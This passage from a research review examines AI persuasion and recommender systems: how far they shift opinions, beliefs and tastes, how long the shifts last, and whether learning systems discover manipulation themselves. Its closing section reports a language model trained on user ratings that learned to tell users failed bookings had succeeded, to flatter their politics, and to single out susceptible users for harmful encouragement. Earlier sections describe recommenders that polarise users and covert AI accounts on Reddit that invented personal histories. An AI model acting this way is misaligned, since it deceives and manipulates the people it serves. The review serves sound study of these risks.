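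Two further studies changed the recommendations without a platform's help. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube with real videos and tilted its recommendations towards one side of a political issue. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, this had little effect on participants' policy views. But the exposure was short, and the researchers warn that academic experiments can't reliably detect very small effects.

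Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, asked 1,256 users of X to install a browser extension during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic actions, and the extension moved those posts up or down in users' feeds. People who saw fewer of them came to feel about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw more came to feel about two degrees colder.

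The difference may lie in what the researchers altered. Showing the newest posts first changes the supply of many kinds of post at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed the supply of one kind of post and measured the feeling it was most likely to affect. A system that adjusts a feed to raise a score could be just as selective.

### Where is all the persuasion?

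Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as in the laboratory, the effects should be visible by now. Campaigns in the 2026 American midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also cites CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* on a campaign whose chatbots texted voters. Only 1.7 percent replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or two to three of every thousand voters texted. The foreign influence operations described in OpenAI's first report on the subject had failed to attract real audiences.

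Tadepalli thinks experiments are persuasion on "easy mode", because people have volunteered their attention and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks getting attention is the hard part. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once a campaign has paid to reach people, a useful but limited saving compared with $100 by traditional methods.

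The election results are weak evidence for the argument. Advertisements made with AI are still advertisements, so their failure is little evidence of how conversations affect people. A four-point polling error could also easily hide a one-point effect in either direction. The basic income experiment is much better evidence, because it compares similar people with and without the persuasion.

One reply is that AI has already persuaded people outside the laboratory. In an experiment Linch cites, researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The accounts changed more minds than about 98 percent of the forum's users, partly by inventing personal histories, including that of a rape victim. But people post on that forum to invite counterarguments, so the accounts had an unusually willing audience. Linch also gives the experiments less weight than AI's apparent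 weakness at persuading people in the world.

Another reply is that exposure will grow. Millions of Americans now use chatbots for information about elections, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has started the kind of conversation that the hidden arguments depended on. Such requests are still rare. They made up about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

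A determined company could also train its chatbot to persuade. Velez and colleagues only gave theirs an instruction, whereas the UK AI Security Institute found, in experiments with 76,977 people, that training a model for persuasion could make it up to 51 percent more persuasive. If the chatbot had no more opportunities to persuade than before, a gain of half would raise its effect only from 0.034 to about 0.05 standard deviations, and reaching people more often would matter more.

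The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises roughly this worry. It describes a hypothetical system that can influence a person's friends, colleagues and social media at once. No experiment has tested anything like that, and Tadepalli's argument does not address it, since he explicitly sets aside AI that controls a platform's recommendations. The evidence that persuasion has been weak in practice therefore applies best to messages that people can ignore, and least to systems that decide what people see.

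### Almost nobody measured taste

Most of these experiments were about politics, and most measured attitudes to a policy.

| Study | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Policy attitude; choice (a donation) |
| Velez and colleagues | Policy attitude |
| Maier and colleagues | Choice (a donation) |
| Choi and colleagues | Choice (hypothetical) |
| Sabour and colleagues | Choice and ratings of options (hypothetical) |
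| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Policy attitude |
| Smith and colleagues | Belief |
| The 2020 Facebook and Instagram studies | Policy attitude; belief; feelings about parties and candidates |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Policy attitude; belief; feelings about parties |
| Liu and colleagues | Policy attitude |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Feelings about the other party |

None of these experiments measured tastes, such as a preference for one kind of music over another, or broad values, such as security or achievement. The closest they came to measuring a taste was measuring feelings towards a political party, which are a form of liking. The month-long trial of companion chatbots is the main exception, because it asked people how much they wanted such companionship in future.

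This makes it hard to apply the numbers to the bossa nova listener. Her taste might be easier to change than a political opinion, since nobody is campaigning against bossa nova and she has no party to be loyal to. It might also be harder, because the most persuasive AI seems to persuade by making claims, and claims won't make her enjoy a song she finds dull. We therefore can't infer how easily tastes change from either the small effects of feeds on political attitudes or the large effects of conversations.

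A change in someone's policy attitudes also doesn't show that their values have changed. A woman who cares about security may turn against basic income after reading that it would raise prices, but still care about security as much as before. If values do change, they probably change over years, so a three-month experiment would not detect the change.

A direct test would assign new users of a music app to different mixtures of genres for several months. It would then offer everyone the same unranked selection and record what they chose and how much they enjoyed it. The test would need about 27,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift as small as 0.034 standard deviations, though good records of their earlier tastes would reduce that number. A streaming company has enough listeners to run it, but would have to stop personalising music for the participants during the test.

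## How long do induced changes last?

Suppose a streaming company runs that test for three months, giving some users extra bossa nova. At the end, those users pick bossa nova 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for everyone else. The company then gives everyone the ordinary app and measures how much of the 10-point gap remains a year later.

### Measuring what remains

A good study follows its control group for as long as it follows the people it tried to influence, because the control group's preferences can change too. Suppose that after a year the first group still picks bossa nova 28 percent of the time, but a hit film has raised the other group's figure to 26 percent. Only 2 of the original 10 points remain, even though the first group's own figure has barely fallen.

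Researchers often summarise fading with a half-life, the time in which half of an induced shift disappears once the influence stops. If the shift keeps shrinking at the same rate, then

shift remaining = initial shift × (1/2)^(time / half-life)

With a half-life of two months, a 10-point shift falls to 5 points after two months, 2.5 after four and 1.25 after six. A fall from 10 points to 2 over a year implies a half-life of about five months if the rate of decay was constant. Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether it was, because the shift might have fallen to 2 points in the first week and stayed there.

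Dropout can make a shift look more durable than it is. Suppose the extra bossa nova moved half of the users by 20 points and the rest not at all, for an average of 10. A year later every shift has halved, so the true average is 5. If the users who didn't shift have left the app, the average among those who remain is 10, and the company will think the shift hasn't faded. It can avoid this particular mistake by comparing the remaining users' average shift with the same users' earlier average, which was 20.

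Asking the same people repeatedly can make a change look more durable than it is, because someone who remembers her last answer may repeat it to be consistent, even after her opinion has drifted back. A control group doesn't fully solve this, because the two groups gave different answers the first time and may each repeat them. One remedy is to question some people in each group only at the follow-up.

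### Advertisements fade within days

Early in the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, researchers randomly chose when advertisements for the incumbent, Rick Perry, started in each media market and how heavily they ran. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) describe this as the first large experiment with paid political advertising. It used about $2 million of television and radio time, and a telephone poll tracked opinion during the campaign.

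Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the advertisements aired, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL. The following week, the effect was −0.17 points, or practically nothing. At full volume the advertising cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter persuaded, but buying it two weeks before an election would probably have been a waste of money.

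*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) estimates more precisely how fast the effects fade, using records of where advertisements ran matched with surveys of voters. In the 2000 presidential race, the half-life of an advertisement's effect was about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the immediate effects were larger but the half-life was only one to two days. These estimates depend more on statistical assumptions than the Texas results do, because the campaigns chose where to advertise.

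A small part of the effect in the presidential race lasted at least six weeks. A constant half-life of four days can't explain that, since it would leave less than a thousandth of the shift by then. Hill and colleagues suggest that voters form opinions in two ways. Many construct an opinion when someone asks for it, from whatever comes to mind, so an advertisement affects them only while they remember it. Others adjust a running judgement as they listen and keep the judgement after forgetting the advertisement. Hill and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Dennis Chong and James Druckman in which most of the effect of strong arguments about urban growth had gone after 21 days, though it lasted among the few people who most enjoyed thinking hard.

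Attention may also explain why the effects of written arguments tend to last longer than those of advertisements. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that reading one of five opinion pieces shifted people's views on the issue by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the shift persisted for at least a month. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that televised issue advertisements could also change opinions, but they suggest that groups hoping for change that outlasts the advertisements may do better with personal conversations, as reported in Khan's *Interest Groups and TV Ads*.

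An influence that fades in days can still matter if it is repeated. Suppose a feed moves someone's opinion by 1 point every day, and each day's effect has a half-life of four days. The effects add up until the opinion has moved by about 6 points, at which point each new effect only replaces what has faded. The opinion stays there as long as the daily influence continues, and most of the change disappears within about two weeks if it stops. Real influence would probably weaken with repetition, so the total would be smaller. Hill and colleagues make the same point about wartime propaganda and constant partisan argument, which can hold an opinion in place even if each message is soon forgotten.

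### Conversations with AI fade more slowly

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the British experiments in which AI out-argued champion debaters. Of the roughly 4,000 who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated their agreement again, most of them about ten months after the conversation and some after only five.

| Persuader | Shift right after the conversation | Shift 5 to 10 months later |
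|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

Both columns cover the same conversations, limited to participants who returned. About 14 percent of the AI's effect remained, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 26 percent. The humans' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. People were about equally likely to return whether they had talked to an AI or a human, and the AI's advantage remained after adjusting for dropout.

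The effect on donations was even less durable. When participants in the charity experiment made a new decision about giving four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it. Save the Children still kept the money from the first decision. A system that needs a person to act only once may succeed even if the person's willingness to give doesn't last.

An earlier experiment by an overlapping team measured persistence over a shorter period. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41 percent, more persuasive than a written message, which implies that the conversation produced a shift of about 10 points. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained, which corresponds to a half-life of 20 to 24 days. If the effect had kept fading at that rate, only about 1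 percent would have remained after five months and almost nothing after ten.

The 14 percent in the newer follow-up is much more than that. The two studies used different models and different people, so we can't simply join their results into one curve. But they fit the pattern in the advertising research, in which most of a shift fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer. If that is right, a half-life estimated in the first month will underestimate the later effects.

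### The belief that did not come back

A single conversation with an AI seems to have had an effect that hardly faded. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to change their minds. Others talked to the AI about a neutral topic.

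In the first of two main experiments, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale among people who had discussed it than among those who had not. The researchers contacted participants again after 10 days and after two months and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. About 14 percent of people missed the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that all of them had returned to their original belief, the estimated effect was still 12.7 points, about three-quarters of the initial one.

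The researchers have since had to revise these figures. In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the public dataset contained stray rows and that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently. That September Costello and colleagues posted corrected data on 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. In their revised summary, they still report that the effect remained after two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. I therefore trust the direction and rough size of the effect more than the exact numbers.

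This effect may have lasted longer than the effect on policy opinions, more than half of which vanished within a month, because the AI answered each person's own reasons for believing the theory. People may therefore have revised their overall judgement of it instead of just remembering some new arguments. Someone who has concluded that a piece of evidence is fake doesn't need to remember the rebuttal. People also hear opposing arguments about policy in the news every week, whereas most probably hear little about the moon landing. Or the effect may only appear to have lasted because people remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. Questions can affect whether people report such beliefs. In the first experiment, which began by asking about 15 well-known theories, 72 percent of people described a conspiracy theory they believed. In the second, which skipped that list and worded the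 request differently, 65 percent did.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scepticism carries over to new events. Participants talked with a language model in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. After each event, these conversations lowered belief in the person's chosen theory by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation.

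A second attempt on Trump's life came two months after the first. People who had discussed the first attempt with the AI were less likely than the others to think that the truth about the second would stay hidden. But in the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, with 872 people, those who had talked to the AI about a month earlier were just as inclined as the control groups to see a conspiracy behind a church shooting in Michigan. They did score about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

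The researchers also measured persistence by checking whether people whose belief fell furthest during the experiment were less conspiratorial a month later. This analysis can reveal a pattern when the randomized comparison doesn't, but it can't establish the cause. Something other than the conversation might have lowered a person's belief at the time and still be lowering it a month later. For that reason, Costello, Rabb and colleagues treat these results as only suggestive.

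### Undoing a shift

A shift that would last if left alone may still be easy to reverse. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. For some participants, a version with its safeguards removed argued for the theory, and their belief rose by 13.6 points. The researchers then told them the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it started. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 15.4 after the correction.

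So people did not hold on to their new beliefs. But the correction came in the same session, before they had repeated the theory to friends or built other opinions on it. It also came with a confession, which gave them a reason to distrust everything the first AI had said. Someone who learned of the deception six months later might have forgotten which opinions it had affected.

Correction also requires a false claim. If the bossa nova listener came to like the genre because the app falsely told her that a critic she admires loves it, the company can retract the claim. But if she came to like it by hearing it every morning, there is no claim to retract. The company could stop playing it or play her more of something else, but neither would work by correcting a false belief.

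### The brands people grew up with

The strongest evidence that an induced taste can last comes from grocery purchases. Americans in different states buy different brands of the same products, partly because shops in each place stock, price and advertise them differently. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow, 2012) studied people who had moved between states to separate the effects of those present conditions from the effects of past experience. It combined the purchases of about 38,000 households with information about where people had lived and when they had moved.

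Suppose a woman moves from the state where she grew up, where a brand of coffee has a 60 percent share, to one where it has a 40 percent share. She would buy like her new neighbours as soon as she arrived if only prices, shelves and advertisements mattered, and would go on buying like her old ones if only her upbringing mattered. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that, on average, about 60 percent of the gap between the two states' buying patterns closes right away, and half of what is left takes more than 20 years to close.

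| Time since the move | Expected share of the old brand |
|---|---|
| Before moving | 60% |
| Just after | 48% |
| More than 20 years later | 44% |
| If she had always lived there | 40% |

The 12 points that disappear on arrival came from what the shops around her offered, not from her taste. The 8 points that remain are an induced preference shift, because she would not have them if she had grown up elsewhere. A feed's effects could divide the same way. When an app stops promoting bossa nova, some of the extra listening should end at once because the songs are harder to find, and only the rest is evidence about taste.

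The groceries study compared people who had moved recently with people who had moved long ago, rather than following the same people for decades, and the two groups may differ in other ways. It also did not assign people to states at random. But the pattern covers more than 200 kinds of product, and it would be odd if people who liked a particular coffee for reasons unrelated to where they had lived so often came from the states where it sold best.

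The persistence also depends on the movers' own purchases. Each time the woman buys her old brand, she renews her familiarity with it, so her preference doesn't have to last 20 years on the original influence alone. The movers had also often spent many years among their old brands, whereas the payments to use phones less lasted three weeks, and their effect mostly faded within six weeks. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that brand preferences explain 40 percent of the geographic variation in market shares and give established brands a lasting advantage over newcomers. An app that reaches people first may give a similar advantage to whatever it plays.

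### How stable are deeper preferences?

Personality, attitudes to risk and basic values change more slowly than shallow preferences such as a taste in coffee, though how slowly depends on age and on how researchers measure them.

The usual measure of stability is the correlation between people's scores at two times. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same place in the ranking and 0 if the first ranking does not help predict the second. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio (2000) pooled 152 long-run studies of personality and adjusted the results to an interval of about seven years. They found that rankings shift a good deal in youth and become mostly stable in adulthood. The correlation rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, then levelled off at around 0.74 after 50.

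Attitudes to risk look more stable on some tests than on others. Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and retested some of the adults six months later. People's descriptions of their own risk-taking were much more stable than their choices in gambling games. So if a chatbot got someone to pick a riskier gamble, that would be weak evidence of a change in the person's general attitude to risk.

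Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that when people were ranked by how strongly they held each value, their positions stayed largely the same. But the correlations used to measure this stability would miss a change that affected everyone equally. If a feed made all its users value security a little more, their ranking would stay the same.

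Ordinary stability also doesn't show that a preference would resist a determined influence. If the people in the groceries study had never moved, their taste in coffee would have seemed as fixed as their personalities. People's values may also be stable because their jobs, friends and surroundings tend to stay the same. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel (2011) found that Americans who had lived through poor stock-market returns were less willing to take financial risks, sometimes decades later. The experience may have changed their expectations of the market rather than their taste for risk, but the effect lasted either way.

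A few experiments have tried to change deeper preferences directly. Mirjam Stieger and colleagues (2021) gave 1,523 adults a smartphone coaching app for three months to help them change a personality trait of their choice. Participants reported changes in the direction they wanted, and these were still present three months after the coaching ended. The waiting-list control group later got the app too, so the last follow-up had no untreated group for comparison. The participants also wanted to change, so the result is a poor guide to what an app could do without users' agreement.

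In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist Milton Rokeach told students that they seemed to care more about their own freedom than other people's, because they ranked freedom far above equality. Their ranking of equality rose, and 15 to 17 months later it was still higher relative to a control group's. Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv (2014) used short exercises to make students value helping others more, and the change lasted at least four weeks. Their three experiments included only 142 students in total, and Rokeach's comment was so pointed that his students may have remembered which answer made them look better. Still, these results suggest that short interventions can sometimes affect values.

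The table below compares these studies by the kind of preference they measured. The influences ranged from a few minutes of conversation to years of shopping, so the differences in persistence don't show that brand tastes are inherently more durable than opinions. The last row is empty because no experiment appears to have changed people's taste through a feed and then measured how much of the change remained months after the intervention stopped.

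| Kind of preference | Study | Typical shift | Follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand taste | Bronnenberg and colleagues | 40% of the gap between two states | More than 20 years | About half |
| Choice of candidate | Gerber and colleagues | 4.7 points | 1 week | None detectable |
| Policy attitude | Coppock and colleagues | 0.5 points out of 7 | 1 month | Still detectable |
| Policy attitude | *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | About 10 points out of 100 | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
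| Policy attitude | Hackenburg and colleagues | 12.9 points out of 100 | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Belief | Costello, Pennycook and Rand | 16.8 points out of 100 | 2 months | About 75% to 100% |
| Value | Rokeach | Higher ranking of equality | 15 to 17 months | Still detectable |
| Value | Arieli and colleagues | Higher rating of helping others | 4 weeks | Still detectable |
| Taste for what a feed promotes | | | | |

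## Do learning systems find these mechanisms by themselves?

Without that experiment, researchers have mostly studied simulated users. They write rules for how a user's taste changes, reward a recommender system for engagement, and see whether it learns to change that taste. Such a simulation can show what a system would learn under those rules, but not whether real people's tastes change that way.

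### Three equations for a changing taste

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, wrote equations for three mechanisms from psychology: exposure, conditioning and adaptation. In their simulations, a list of numbers describes each item and a list of the same length describes the user's taste. For a song, the numbers might stand for its tempo or how much guitar it has. To get the user's rating, the simulation multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the results and throws in a little random noise. After each recommendation, her taste changes by one or more of these amounts:

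exposure = *γ* × (song − taste)

conditioning = *γ* × size of surprise × (song − taste), or (−song − taste) if the song disappointed her

adaptation = *γ* × (baseline − taste)

Here *γ* is a fraction that sets the strength of each effect. Exposure moves her taste towards whatever the app plays, and adaptation pulls it back towards a fixed baseline. Conditioning depends on how much her rating of a song differs from a weighted average of her earlier ratings. Her taste should move towards a song she rates above that average and away from one she rates below it. The printed formula subtracts the rating and the average in the wrong order, which would reverse this effect, but the text makes the intended direction clear.

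Suppose her recent songs averaged 3 and the next one earns a 4. The formula gives a surprise of about 0.79, so with *γ* at 0.1 her taste moves about 8 percent of the way towards the song. If the song earns a 2 instead, her taste moves about 8 percent of the way towards the song's mirror image, which has the same numbers with their signs reversed. For a kind of song she likes, the mirror image is further from her taste than the song is, so a disappointment moves her taste more than a pleasant surprise of the same size.

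In the exposure equation, if the listener's original taste is at 0, bossa nova is at 100 and *γ* is 0.1, the first play moves her taste 10 points toward bossa nova and the second moves it 9. The distance left after *n* plays is 100 × 0.9^*n*. After seven plays it is 48, so about half the distance has closed.

Now add a baseline pull of 0.01, as in some of the simulations. Her taste settles where the two pulls cancel:

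0.1 × (100 − taste) = 0.01 × taste, so taste = 10/0.11 ≈ 91

| Bossa nova plays | Taste with exposure only | Taste with a baseline pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 52 | 51 |
| 20 | 88 | 82 |
| 50 | 99 | 91 |

When the music stops, only the baseline pull acts on her taste, removing 1 percent of the shift at each step. The shift therefore takes 69 steps to halve, or about ten weeks if a step is a day. Her taste took only about six steps to get halfway to 91.

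That half-life assumes the app then plays nothing. If it switches to pop, the exposure equation applies to pop too, and about seven songs will move her taste halfway to pop. So how long a taste lasts in this model depends mostly on what the app plays next.

In the equation, as in real life, each additional exposure to something shifts people's preferences less than the last, but the equation leaves out boredom. It also has exposure shift preferences towards things people dislike as readily as towards anything else, whereas the people who kept sniffing a cheese-scented pen never came to like it more.

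### A recommender that looks better on both measures

Curmei and colleagues tested several recommenders on these simulated users. Under the exposure equation, a recommender that always offered the item with the highest predicted rating ended up repeating one item, and the user's taste converged on it. A recommender that chose items at random kept the user's taste near the middle of the catalogue.

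Under the conditioning equation, tastes swung back and forth. A good song raised the user's taste for its genre, so the next song in that genre pleased her even more, until her expectations caught up. Then a slight disappointment started a decline that continued until she lost interest in everything. Her interest returned only when another genre happened to surprise her. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in psychology and accept that their equation may be at fault.

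Curmei and colleagues' most useful result concerns how companies judge recommenders. If tastes are fixed, a rule called softmax gives the best trade-off between engagement and variety. It offers items with higher predicted ratings more often, but doesn't always offer the top one. Curmei and colleagues altered the rule to offer only items in the direction the user's taste had just moved. The altered rule did worse than softmax when tastes were fixed, but when tastes followed the exposure equation, it beat softmax on both engagement and the diversity of what people consumed.

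It did so by shifting the user's taste from one kind of item to another across the catalogue, so that she enjoyed many kinds in turn. A company that compared the two versions on these measures would choose the one that changed its users more, and might see the variety as a success. But the researchers wrote this rule by hand, so the result shows that the usual measures can reward a change of taste, but it doesn't show that a system would learn to produce one. They also didn't fit any of the three equations to data from real users.

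### Forecasting a shift before it happens

In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a system trained with reinforcement learning did learn to shift users' tastes. Such systems learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The simulated users followed a version of the theory of chosen preferences, so they adopted tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. Some tastes made users' choices more predictable, which let the system get more engagement from them.

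Carroll and colleagues compared a system trained to maximise engagement over many steps with one that considered only the next choice. The first system moved nearly everyone to similar tastes, and the second moved people in the same direction, but less.

Carroll and colleagues scored the items users chose against users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a feed that picked items at random. They call the changes in taste under the random feed "natural" shifts. They then retrained both systems with a penalty for departing from the original and natural tastes.

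| System | Score by current taste | Score by original taste | Score by natural taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system raised engagement by about 31 percent over the short-sighted one, but its selections were worth nothing by the standard of users' original preferences. The penalty mostly fixed this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but the long-horizon system lost 30 percent, which would matter to most companies.

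A company can't look up its users' tastes as these researchers could, so the researchers also tested whether a company could estimate them. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories, each recording ten rounds of what a user saw and chose. The network estimates a user's current taste, a fixed formula turns the estimate into a predicted choice, and training corrects the network when the prediction is wrong. To forecast a new recommender's effect, the company runs it to get a recommendation, uses the network to predict the user's choice, adds that choice to the history and repeats.

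The forecasts were nearly as good as ones made with full knowledge of the rules governing the simulated users. When the researchers trained a long-horizon system entirely inside the learned model, it also shifted the simulated users' tastes, scoring −1.24 by their original tastes. A system could therefore learn from old records how to change tastes, without first experimenting on anyone.

However, the network overestimated how well the worst system, the long-horizon one without a penalty, would score when judged by natural taste. It estimated 2.05, when the true score was −1.09. The network still ranked that system below the one with a penalty, so a company could use it to choose between the two but not to certify that either was harmless.

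Treating a random feed as natural is also a problem. Under Curmei and colleagues' exposure equation, random recommendations pull everyone's tastes towards the middle of the catalogue, so a system that matched them would still change tastes. Carroll and colleagues offer the random feed only as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They also acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would manipulate its users. Curmei and colleagues criticise them for not discussing whether the theory behind the simulated users is relevant to recommender systems.

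### Short-sighted systems that invest

Although the short-sighted system did less damage, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how rewarding systems only for the next click can fail to prevent the problem.

The researchers used a game in which cooperating loses half a point immediately and earns a full point on the next turn. A learner rewarded only for the current turn should never cooperate, and ordinary learners of this kind almost never did. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large groups and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated. Learners that tended to cooperate scored well because they were also receiving the rewards of their earlier cooperation, so the researchers' procedure copied them.

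A company makes a similar selection when it runs several versions of an app for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement. Even if each version optimizes only for immediate engagement, the month-long comparison favours any version that happens to make users easier to please later.

Selection isn't always necessary. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, kept cooperating on 80 to 90 percent of turns in three of five runs, even though it was set to ignore future rewards. It usually repeated its last action, so cooperation usually followed earlier cooperation, and the algorithm credited the later action with the reward for the earlier one.

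Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose software learned to predict clicks. Each time the site put a topic at the top, that user's interest in the topic rose, and users who disliked the top story came back less often. Adding selection made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of visitors change faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained.

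That last effect could mislead anyone who tracks average taste. If a music app drives away everyone except bossa nova fans, its average user's taste will shift sharply even though no individual's taste has changed.

The researchers tried to remove the benefit of such investments by rotating learners between separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This worked in the game but not on the simulated news site. They stress that they built the changes in users into the simulation. They found that a different training procedure can increase those changes even when the score stays the same.

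### Polarise first, please later

In another simulation, the learned strategy was easy to see. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated a Q-learning system that recommended 30 political articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking any other. Each article from the opposing side made the user more likely to click articles from their own side, up to 75 percent.

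The system used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to find out a user's political leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed them the left-wing articles they had come to like more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, what they already liked. It also used the strategy on types of user that had not appeared in training.

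Manipulating users gained the system few extra clicks. A crude alternative, which recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best, got about as many. Some of its random articles also came from the opposing side, so it may have benefited from accidentally polarising users a little. Yet when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained their system, it repeatedly learned the manipulative strategy. A company therefore can't assume that a system won't change its users just because it could do about as well without changing them.

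The simulation makes polarisation easy, though. A few articles are enough to change a user, nothing outside the feed affects users, and the system can be trained on the same five types of user as many times as necessary.

### Steering real people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network on people's choices in a simple game so that it could predict what a player would do next. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to steer that network, and tested the adversary on new people playing the game.

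In the first game, 157 people chose repeatedly between two squares, and each choice could win them a cent. The adversary had to make them prefer one square, the target, while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each square. A reward counted as assigned even if the player picked the other square and never saw it. Players chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from equal rewards.

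In simulated games, the adversary began by steadily rewarding the target square. Once the player had settled on it, the adversary used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to pick that square. It also began to reward the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later without much affecting the player's choices. Nobody had programmed the adversary to use intermittent reward, one of the mechanisms in this report; it learned to do so in training.

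In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it had no access to the person's responses. It put more of the rare symbols near the end, and people made 11.7 errors on average instead of 9.5.

In the third game, a player could invest money with the adversary over ten rounds. The experimenters tripled each investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. When its goal was to make as much as possible, it repaid generously at first and then cut its repayments sharply. When its goal was equal earnings for both sides, it also repaid generously at first to encourage investment but then shared the proceeds more evenly, which shows that the same method can benefit the player.

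This kind of steering needs a good model of the person. Dezfouli and colleagues tested two adversaries on their model of human players. The adversary trained on human data steered the model to the target choice 76 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the one trained against a standard learning algorithm. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* reports simulations of a similar game. A reward schedule optimised for the right model of the player produced 64 percent target choices, one based on general principles produced 55 percent, and one optimised for the wrong model produced 53 percent.

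But these experiments don't show that anyone's tastes changed. Money was the players' only reason to prefer one square over another, and they probably chose the target because it seemed to pay better. The adversary found its own tactics, but Dezfouli and colleagues gave it the goal of influencing people by rewarding it directly for steering them.

### Training on a thumbs-up

Language models can learn from users' feedback in a similar way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained one to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The conversations included requests for personal advice, political questions and attempts to book a trip.

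The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of these settings, but within a few rounds it was gaming the feedback. For example, it learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because the simulated users could not see the error and gave better ratings to good news. It also learned to agree with users' political views and to encourage bad decisions they were inclined to make.

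In the advice setting, the researchers then made only some users susceptible. These users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from clues in their background information. It encouraged them in harmful choices and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

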